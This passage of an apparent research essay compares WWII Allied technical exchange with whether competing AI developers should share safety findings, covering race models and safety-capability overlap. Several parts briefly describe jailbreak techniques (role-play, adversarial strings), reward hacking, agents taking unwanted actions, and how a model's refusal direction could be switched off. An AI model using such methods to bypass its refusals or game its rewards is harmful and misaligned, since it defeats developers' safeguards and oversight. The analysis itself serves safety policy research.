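This change would have let Britain protect the Quebec Agreement without lying. The Soviets could still have drawn conclusions from a refusal, though an unexplained refusal reveals less than one that cites a secret treaty. But because Blackett's draft did not require reasons, any government could more easily have refused out of mere reluctance, and the others could not have told whether it was protecting a real secret or just being unhelpful.

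British officials in Washington took the proposal to the State Department in October 1943. Blackett argued that the three powers should pool what they knew before attacking Japan together. The Soviets, for instance, could use a radar device for guiding airborne landings when they invaded Manchuria. Elbridge Durbrow, who handled the proposal at the State Department, supported it at first and wrote a memorandum in its favour on 8 December.

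By 23 December he suspected another motive, writing that the British might be trying to protect their collaboration with the United States from the escape clause. Turchetti thinks the Americans gave this suspicion more weight than the treaty's advantages. In January 1944 the American members of an Allied intelligence committee objected, and the American Chiefs of Staff then called the treaty unnecessary. By March, Lyttelton's committee regarded the draft as dead.

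The American objection is a little odd, because Britain was trying to protect a secret that was also American. But only Britain had promised to give the Soviets reasons for its refusals. The United States had no general agreement with them on technical information, so it could refuse any request without signing anything.

### Synthetic rubber

The Americans had their own reasons to doubt that the Soviets would reciprocate, mainly a long negotiation over synthetic rubber that began with an American mistake.

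Japan's entry into the war cut off about 90 percent of the normal American rubber supply. The Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years, and in February 1942 it offered a full exchange of information, which American officials did not accept. Roosevelt later appointed a committee of Conant, Compton and Baruch to examine the shortage. In their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942), they warned that military and export needs alone would exhaust the stock of natural rubber before the end of the following summer. They could find no satisfactory explanation for the failure to ask for Soviet help. They thought that if the officials had accepted the offer, plants using Soviet processes might already have been well on the way to completion.

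Conant's advice on rubber was consistent with the test he proposed that December for atomic information, because the United States was about to build rubber plants and could use Soviet experience at once.

Richard (1944), in *Extent of Dispersal of U.S. Technical Information to Foreign Countries*, describes an American attempt to take up the offer. Richard worked for the American wartime economic administration, and his account gives only its side. A mission under Ernest Pittman, the president of a chemical company, flew to Moscow in December 1942 with permission to exchange the latest American data. It spent several weeks on generalities and then toured three factories, where its hosts said that details were available only in Moscow. Back in Moscow, officials told the visitors on 20 February 1943 that they would not get the details there either, but might get them from a Soviet mission to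 the United States. That mission had already arrived, and the Americans in Moscow had not been told it was leaving. Pittman's group withdrew its offer and waited another five weeks to get out of the country.

In March the Soviet mission said it would exchange nothing until the Americans agreed to supply equipment and technical help for plants making six products. Colonel Bradley Dewey, a senior official of the American rubber programme, replied that he had no authority over equipment and that private companies owned two of the processes. The Soviets approached the companies, then returned to Dewey in July and offered to negotiate on Pittman's original terms.

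By then many of the new American plants were running, and their operators had solved most of the problems that Soviet experience could have helped with. Only refinements remained, and some of them would have meant rebuilding equipment and slowing production. Dewey refused to reopen the old offer. The Americans were still interested in the Soviet process for making butadiene, a main ingredient of the rubber, from alcohol. But in June 1944 the head of the Soviet mission announced that he could exchange information on everything except that process.

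Richard concluded that the Soviets had bargained as hard as they could once they had something the Americans badly needed, despite all the American aid they were receiving. He did not blame them for every delay. They may also have really needed the equipment they demanded, since they had lost between 50,000 and 60,000 tons of annual rubber-making capacity to the German advance. Still, both sides had treated the information as something to sell, and it lost most of its value to the war effort while they argued over terms.

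The Americans shared some industrial technology under terms that limited its use. In July 1944, at the government's request, Du Pont let the Soviets use its synthetic rubber patents free until the end of the war but reserved the right to payment for later production (Grey River Argus, *Synthetic Rubber*, 1944). The government made a similar arrangement for six refineries producing high-octane gasoline. Such terms depended on the Soviets keeping their word after the war. Kennan (1945), then the senior American diplomat in Moscow, reported that Soviet engineers had asked to ship home descriptions of 9,300 plastics patents. The Soviet Union did not protect patents registered only abroad, and Kennan pointed out that it had been copying foreign machinery and processes for years.

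### What each ally released

The American armed services were much more generous with equipment. A Joint Chiefs of Staff policy let them release information on even top secret equipment if they intended it "to assist the Soviets to kill Germans" or if it was for use from Soviet bases. This was close to purpose-limited sharing. Richard reports that releases became increasingly liberal in 1943 and 1944. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development, however, gave the Soviets no research outside medicine.

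The Americans also did not insist on equal treatment. In spring 1943 some Army and Navy officers wanted to make further aid conditional on American attachés getting the same access in the Soviet Union that Soviet attachés had in the United States. According to an Army history hosted by ibiblio, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, advised against it because the first principle was to help the Soviets as much as possible.

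From 30 September 1942, the British kept a tally of requests and disclosures. By mid-1943 it suggested that the Soviets were learning about British equipment while too often refusing to describe their own. Turchetti mentions refusals on artillery and on turbines designed by the physicist Pyotr Kapitza. American officials had the same complaint. Carroll Wilson, an adviser to Bush, wrote that the Soviets had "disclosed practically nothing".

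On paper, British policy was still generous in some respects. A Cabinet paper summarised by History Commons recommended immediately granting any Soviet request that contributed to defeating the enemy. For other requests, it left the tactics to the advice of the general who headed the British mission in Moscow. According to UK Parliament's *British and Russian officers exchange of*, a minister told Parliament in December 1943 that machinery for a "full and free exchange" of military information already existed.

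In private, the British were about to release much less. After Blackett's draft failed, Lyttelton decided to let the 1942 agreement fall into disuse. Cherwell argued in spring 1944 that the Soviets should get little high-grade information on complex, modern equipment before Germany's defeat, especially as nobody knew whether they would fight Japan. The committee kept sending small amounts of low-grade material to appease them. It also stopped asking for anything in return, because bargaining would have prompted more Soviet requests. In June, with Allied troops advancing in Normandy, the government told Blackett to share as little as possible, and in July the Chiefs of Staff told the mission in Moscow not to mention the agreement.

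By the end of 1944 the United States had released technical details on 246 items and Britain on 11. A gap this large shows that their policies had diverged, but the count gives a repair manual the same weight as a new radar set. It also leaves out whatever Soviet engineers learned while inspecting American factories. Richard admitted that no government agency had any record of this.

### Rivalry or lack of verification

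One explanation for these failures is that the partners were rivals, and so shared less as the common enemy weakened. The British retreat fits this well. By 1944 Britain had less need of Soviet help than in 1942 and more reason to think about the peace, though it was no worse at checking Soviet disclosures. The rubber talks also fit, because the Americans knew exactly which process the Soviets were withholding and knowing this did not help them get it.

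Despite their rivalry, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union exchanged intelligence about the Germans. In *Sharing Secrets with Stalin*, the historian Bradley Smith found that this exchange was extensive and, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary, lasted until the final days of the war. Another review of the book calls the exchange "voluminous and vital". The American and Soviet intelligence chiefs agreed to start exchanging certain information at once, without waiting for a final Soviet decision on wider cooperation, according to the CIA's *Memoranda OSS NVKD Liaison*. A report on German troops helps an ally immediately but is worth little a year later, whereas a rubber process or radar design keeps its value after the war, when the ally may be a competitor.

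The other explanation is that neither side could verify what the other was withholding. Each government knew what it had disclosed and which of its requests had been refused, but it could not count secrets it had never heard of, so it could believe that it was giving more than it got. Britain and the United States at least had the Combined Policy Committee, whose members could see what was being withheld. The three powers considered a joint military committee but never created one.

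Verification might have prevented some of the resentment over the tallies, but it would have been dangerous for Britain. A Soviet inspector with enough access to confirm that the British were sharing everything relevant would also have discovered the atomic programme. Rivalry seems to explain more of the record than the lack of verification does, particularly which kinds of information the allies withheld and why Britain cut back when it did. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a government that expects its partner to become an enemy has good reason to keep inspectors out.

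## Whether competing developers have a shared immediate goal

The wartime allies could ask whether a piece of information would help defeat Germany or Japan, but AI developers have no such common enemy. They face several of the same dangers, but they do not necessarily share a goal, because each may prefer to leave the work of avoiding those dangers to others.

### Five candidate goals

A goal is shared if each side gains when the other succeeds, and immediate if the recipient can act on the information now. A report on German troop movements met both conditions. The design of a plutonium plant did not, because in the American view the recipient could not act on it right away.

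| Goal | Does a developer gain if its rival succeeds? | Can the rival act on the information now? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping theft of models | Mostly | Yes |
| Stopping misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing loss of control of agents | Yes for serious accidents, less clearly for everyday faults | Partly |
| Stopping adversarial distillation | Yes, if both sell closed models | Yes |
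| Slowing the pace of development | Yes, even if it does not slow down itself | Only if it trusts the others to slow down too |

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Competing developers share an interest in preventing this because the same intruders may well target a rival next, and a stolen model is dangerous to everyone if misused. Their interests are not identical, since the victim bears most of the loss and a rival might not mind seeing it weakened. Still, a description of how the intruders got in can help other developers immediately without revealing how the victim trains its models.

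Developers also share an interest in preventing misuse. A user whom one company bans for asking how to make a nerve agent can open an account with another the same day, so each company's safeguards work better if the others' safeguards work too. But safeguards that refuse too many harmless requests drive customers away. A company that has learned to refuse only the harmful ones has a better product, which gives it a reason to keep the method to itself.

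Loss of control means that an agent acts against its developer's wishes in ways the developer cannot readily stop. Competitors can be the direct victims, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026 suggests. If one developer finds a hole in the barrier around its test environment, a rival can check for the same hole immediately. The rule is harder to apply to research on controlling much more capable models. A rival that has not built such models cannot use the research now, so the rule gives no reason to share it, even though it might be most valuable if shared early.

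Adversarial distillation is training a model on another company's outputs without permission. Preventing it passes both tests easily. The practice threatens every company that sells access to a closed model, and a list of suspicious accounts is useful immediately, which is presumably why developers already exchange information on it. This is mainly a commercial goal, though. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, but customers also benefit from cheaper models. The two tests show whether competitors share an immediate goal, but not whether achieving it would be good for anyone else.

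Slowing down passes the first test, but in a misleading way. A developer gains when its rival slows down, partly because the danger grows more slowly and partly because the developer can then overtake it. The two might both want a mutual slowdown, but no warning or technique can bring that about. They would need an agreement, which may not be legal, and a way to check that the other side was keeping it.

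### Whether one developer's accident harms the others

The case for a shared goal rests largely on the claim that a serious accident at one developer would hurt them all. If an agent leaks a company's files, customers can't easily tell whether a competing agent is safer by trying it, as they could with ordinary mistakes, because such leaks are rare. Some customers will decide to keep all agents away from their files. Governments may also respond with rules that bind every developer, including those that took precautions. A large enough catastrophe would destroy the competitors along with everybody else.

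On this view, a developer has a selfish reason to help a rival avoid an accident, even if it would be glad to see the rival fail in every other way.

But withholding the finding can also be profitable, because customers value reliability and work on controlling agents often makes them more useful, as Xiaomi's did. If the government later requires a safeguard, a developer that already has it can keep selling while its rivals catch up. This partly reverses the argument from regulation, because a developer might expect an accident at another company to lead to rules that it can meet before its rivals can.

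The first developer to report a fault also takes a risk, because the public may blame that developer alone even if every developer's models have the same fault.

Whether competing developers share an immediate goal depends on the kind of accident they want to prevent. Their common interest is clearest for the worst accidents, because no developer profits from a catastrophe that ruins the industry. When a rival's product has an everyday fault, however, a developer may gain the customers who leave. The same research often applies to both kinds of accident, as research on agents that cheat does, so a developer can have good commercial reasons to withhold a finding that it also has good reasons to share.

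### A condition for sharing

A developer that considers only its own interests will share a finding with a rival if

s × Δp × L > c

where Δp is the amount by which the full finding would lower the rival's probability of an accident, and s is the share of that reduction which survives redaction (so s is 1 for the full finding). L is what the developer itself would lose from the rival's accident. The competitive cost of sending the message is c.

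In a hypothetical case, L is 40 and sharing the full finding would lower the probability of an accident by six percentage points, so Δp is 0.06. Sharing it in full is worth 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 to the developer. If doing so would cost the developer 5 in lost business, it will keep the finding to itself. If it can cut the most sensitive details and preserve 80 percent of the safety benefit, sharing the redacted version is worth 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. The developer will share that version if doing so costs only 1.

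Redaction helps here because it reduces the cost much more than the benefit, but too much redaction makes the message not worth sending. At a cost of 1, the message has to preserve at least 42 percent of the benefit.

The condition leaves out what others would gain. Suppose the accident would cost the rival 100. The full finding would then save the rival 6 and the sender 2.4, which together exceed the 5 that the sender gives up. Together, the two companies would do better with full disclosure, but the sender has no reason to agree unless the rival offers something in return. The condition also leaves out people outside both companies, who may have more to lose than either.

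L is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. It has to account for any customers the developer would win from the rival after the accident, so for small accidents it could be negative, and then no amount of redaction would make sharing worthwhile. Theorists have made very different assumptions about it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models how safe and unsafe strategies spread among competitors, and assumes that a disaster takes away benefits only from those who took the risk. A developer in that model has no selfish reason to warn anyone. Most of the models below assume instead that a disaster hurts all the competitors, which makes L large.

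The condition also suggests why developers might cooperate more readily on preventing theft than on controlling their agents. A developer loses almost nothing by warning others about intruders, so even a small benefit is enough to justify the warning. Sharing a method for controlling agents might prevent a much worse accident, but it might also help a competitor a great deal.

### Sharing capability levels

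A developer could also tell rivals how capable its models are without revealing how it built them. METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete are an example. A rival can't use such a number to build a better model, so the number is not a capability detail as defined here, but the rival can use it to judge how close the race is. Economists and other researchers have formally modeled whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous, and they disagree.

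In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth zero to everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

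The teams may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, the race becomes more dangerous as the teams know more. When all the teams know each other's capability, the leading team can calculate exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. At enmity 1, its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only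 if all the others are weak too.

The second case is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, although complete ignorance is still safest. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. So their result is a reason not to publish a capability ranking of bitter rivals, but it is not a general argument for secrecy.

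In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They modelled two states, not companies, and included a number for how decisive a lead is. When that number is near zero, the winner is almost random. When it is very high, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, as in the earlier model.

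When the model includes luck, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut their safety drastically. The loss of safety outweighs the reduced competition only when leads are very decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once their measure of decisiveness passes about 6. At that point, a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader roughly a 65 percent chance of winning.

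Accurate information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War illustrates both effects. In the late 1950s the American Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have slowed the American build-up. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviets had made more progress on satellites than the Americans thought, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme a higher priority.

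It is unclear where AI development falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate decisive races with technologies that improve on existing ones, where competitors know fairly well how effort turns into progress. AI development resembles this, since developers expect more computing power to produce better models and are often close to each other in progress. But customers can switch to a later model, so coming first may bring little lasting advantage.

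A large gap may not calm the developer that is behind, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a game repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players were not running companies, so this is weak evidence about what a developer would do. But it fits a claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that developers often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough.

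### When competitors can watch each other

In the models above, competitors choose their safety levels once. Real developers can change course when they see what a rival is doing, so knowing a rival's capability level has another use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would hold each other to a safe pace.

In the model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady rate below that maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that ends their profits forever. They can avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does, which is called pacing. Profits rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's.

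Whether the firms pace or race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. If the risk is low enough, they cannot sustain pacing, because either could profit by racing whatever the other did. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing, and a race at full speed from every position is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are possible, and the firms prefer pacing but may still get stuck in a race. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that keeps racing. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races, even though both firms would do better if both slowed down.

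Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their newest models for a fixed time before releasing them. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and firms hide their models for six months, a firm that secretly starts racing will be ahead by three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range, if the risk also stays below a certain ceiling, pacing holds only when the delay is short enough. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator with access to it.

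This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice* because the firms use the information differently. In a race decided by a single choice, a leader uses knowledge of its rival's capability to work out how many precautions it can drop, whereas in a continuing race each firm can use it to check that the other has kept its word. Sharing capability levels therefore seems most useful when developers already have some understanding about pace that the levels could help enforce. Without one, each developer may learn only how hard it has to race.

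Even a firm that would rather stop may keep going if it can't see whether its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers firms facing a risk so high that each would stop if and only if the other did. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

### How much a common danger counts

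A real danger shared by competitors can have little influence on what they do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to compare its influence with that of rivalry. In the paper's setup, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, but a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

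Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Three developers bound by a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would accept a delay that lowered the cumulative risk by 0.25 percent. A developer racing alone would require a reduction of 8.3 percent. Only 0.5 points of the difference arise because it ignores the danger it creates for the others, and the other 7.5 come from the prize. When the developers race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule would extend that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 percent.

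The 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize to make developers race that fast. The prize was therefore bound to explain most of the difference between 0.25 and 8.3 percent, and none of these figures is a forecast. The more robust point is that a danger to everyone does not by itself make competitors want to slow down.

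The model also implies that purpose-limited sharing preserves the incentive to race, because withholding capability findings protects each developer's lead. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would raise the danger for all of them. They would then have no reason to race and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that real publication would fall short of this ideal, because it would come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Sharing capability details could also add to the danger by helping a competitor that is behind catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

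Sharing safety findings may also do less good than expected, because developers can respond to lower risk by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if developers did not speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours pacing over racing, because it lets careful firms advance faster without any risk.

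If Gan is right about this response, a developer should reduce its estimate of Δp before deciding whether to share. In the invented example, a 30 percent reduction would lower the value of the redacted finding from 1.92 to about 1.34. The developer would still send it at a cost of 1, but not at a cost of 1.5.

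## Where safety findings and capability details overlap

The line between safety and capability can be as unclear as the one Conant saw between research and development. Three questions help to classify a particular finding: what the developer would release, what a rival would learn from it besides the warning, and whether a less detailed version would still help the rival avoid harm.

### Three forms of entanglement

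Some safety findings are facts about capability. If a test shows that a model can help design a weapon, nobody can report the danger without also reporting the capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how 26 chat models answered questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with more general ability nearly always answered more of these questions correctly.

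Some techniques improve both safety and capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time and that took unwanted actions during limited internal use. One cause was that OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them, the model also stayed aligned for longer. This training makes an agent both safer and more useful, because it remembers what its user has forbidden as well as what its user asked for.

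Details can also let a rival infer something that the developer never stated. A useful warning usually describes the conditions in which a failure appears, and from "our agents start to ignore instructions on the third day" a rival can infer that the developer runs its agents for three days. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. To explain the result, the paper mentions that this version had been through some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Readers needed this detail, but competitors could also learn a little from it about the order in which Anthropic trains its models.

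Redaction works better for some of these forms of overlap than for others. A developer can often leave out a revealing detail, and it can report a capability as a level instead of a score. But if a technique improves both safety and capabilities, leaving it out also removes the safety benefit.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard historical example of a technique that serves both safety and capability. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This improved products as well as safety because the same procedure trains the model toward the answers people prefer, whether those are refusals to explain how to make a poison or working code.

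*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique as its example of a "capability externality", a gain in performance that comes with a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues present an argument that goes further: people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy their preferences amounts to training it to be smarter, especially when the preferences concern paid work such as completing code or summarising documents.

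A developer that wanted to share only the safety part would have had little to withhold. It could have kept its comparison data private, since comparisons are expensive to collect. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million, according to Chen and colleagues. But the idea can be explained in a paragraph, and a rival that knows it can pay for its own comparisons and use them to improve its product as easily as to make its model safer.

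The safety benefit was also less complete than the commercial one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that models trained this way remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse than their base models at estimating how likely their answers were to be right. Developers make chat models with several kinds of further training, so human feedback may not be the cause.

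### How far safety scores track general ability

Ren and colleagues examined whether a model's score on a safety benchmark mostly reflects how capable the model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they took it as each model's capability score.

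They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100 percent if they are identical, zero if unrelated and minus 100 percent if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

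| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
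| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists the attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general capability. A developer can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

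This evidence is of limited help in deciding what to share. The correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on some safety tests, but a developer deciding whether to share a technique needs to know whether using it to raise one of those scores would also make a model more capable. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent across the chat models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it may still isolate calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) when a researcher compares two techniques on the same model, but they object that researchers tend to forget to hold the model fixed.

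The models also differed greatly in ability. One had half a billion parameters, and another, Mixtral 8x22B, was hundreds of times larger. Frontier developers' models are much closer in ability, so the correlations among them would probably be weaker.

It is more useful for developers to know that the correlations were hard to guess in advance. One older test of robustness, which used questions that people had written to fool the models of the time, correlated with capability at 81.5 percent, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively. Both belong to the field of adversarial robustness, and people had argued in much the same way that each was distinct from capability. A developer that classified its findings by field, as the American plan did with atomic research in 1942, would have put both in the same category.

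### Fixes that leave capability alone

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether safety techniques improve capability, because they changed one model at a time and measured it before and after. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored it on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

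share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if the score on even one test doesn't improve.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a safety test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

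The capability measurements matter more for sharing. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With the reported methods, knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in scores but not a smaller, real loss.

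A rival that adopted one of these methods would probably get a safer model that was slightly worse at following instructions. This is fairly good evidence that developers can separate some fixes from capability gains, but it is not conclusive, because the evaluator tested only three abilities and screened for harm to capability, not improvement. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models go through.

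In a test on one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would align an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sharing the 2,400 examples would reveal little about how Anthropic builds capable models. But a rival would learn one capability detail, that a very small dataset can produce much of the alignment that a long and presumably expensive process does.

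The system that found the fixes is far more entangled than the fixes. To turn it to capability research, a rival would mainly need to change the score that the agents maximise, and Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get for capability than for alignment. Their experiments on the system would help such a rival. When they stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. (They ran each condition only once.)

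Cheap automated research may also make it more useful to share a safety finding without the capability details. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. A rival with similar agents might be able to find its own fix from just a description of the fault and a good test for it. This would not work for faults that nobody knows how to measure.

### Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can send a rival the working input or just describe the kind of attack. Attackers may, for example, add a strange string of characters to a harmful request, ask the model to play a character, or reword the request so that it looks innocent. A rival that hears "Role-play gets past our refusals on chemistry" can write its own role-play tests the same day, but it learns almost nothing about how the developer trains its models.

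The reduced report works because models often share weaknesses. Ren and colleagues used transfer attacks, which attackers develop on one model and try on another. The reduced report does lose some detail. A tester couldn't guess a string found by automated search from any description of it, but could run a similar search.

A dangerous-capability result is harder to reduce. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Rivals learned roughly how far OpenAI had got, which could affect how hard they race, but not how it had got there. They could also act on the news by checking their own next models and isolating their test systems better. (The Frontier Model Forum has a category for findings like this, "capabilities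 of concern".)

A rival would want the test, though, to find out whether its own model has crossed the same line, and sharing the test reveals more. Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive because these techniques can directly improve a product. For example, evaluators still use the instruction to "think step by step", and some developers now include it in their reasoning models' standing instructions. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a precise measure of a dangerous ability would help someone trying to build that ability track their progress.

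### Reward hacking and scalable oversight

Fixes for reward hacking are hard to separate from capability details because developers often make them in the environments where models learn their skills. Xiaomi's full procedure, for example, made its agents more honest and its training more stable. A very general description avoids revealing capability details but is of little use to other developers. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic hypothesises that "updated RL and alignment training environments" explain why biased reasoning has declined in its models over time. That phrase is too vague for a competitor to copy the method or use it to fix its own models.

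The same assessment describes a new test that is much easier to share. The test is a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the agent looks for a hidden piece of text. It is misconfigured so that it can't be solved within the permitted limits, and an honest agent has to give up or report the problem. Any developer could build a similar exercise from this description, which reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. A developer may therefore be able to share a way to detect reward hacking even when it wants to keep its method of fixing it private.

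Scalable oversight is research on supervising models whose work people cannot reliably judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects it with the problem of aligning models smarter than humans. In one version of the problem, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on this task.

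The argument for treating this method as safety research is that without something like it, nobody could tell whether a superhuman model was writing subtly malicious code. The argument against is that developers need the same method to keep improving their models. Once a model's work is too difficult for people to evaluate, its developer needs a better source of feedback to train it further, whatever the training is for.

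Ren and colleagues side largely with the sceptics, because scores on two datasets common in this research, GPQA and QuALITY, correlate with capability at 77.7 and 88.8 percent. These correlations don't settle the matter. An oversight experiment might use a hard question to test whether a weak judge can get a truthful answer out of a stronger model, and ranking models by score does not measure that. Ren and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for feedback on individual reasoning steps and for better performance in mathematics, which sounds much like capability research.

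If a developer released a working oversight method, a rival could use it to train models on any difficult task, but the rival could not use the method if told only that it works. A report of a failure is easier to cut down to a brief statement that is still useful. For example, a developer could report only that its automated judge accepts wrong proofs if they are long enough. This would help a rival with a similar judge avoid trusting it, but it would also help the rival train a model that is better at mathematics.

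### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from its internal workings. For instance, researchers have found a direction in a model's internal activity that is closely connected with refusing requests. When working on jailbreaks, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study combined ordinary safety training with edits to this direction. Someone with a copy of the model could use the same knowledge to switch off its refusals.

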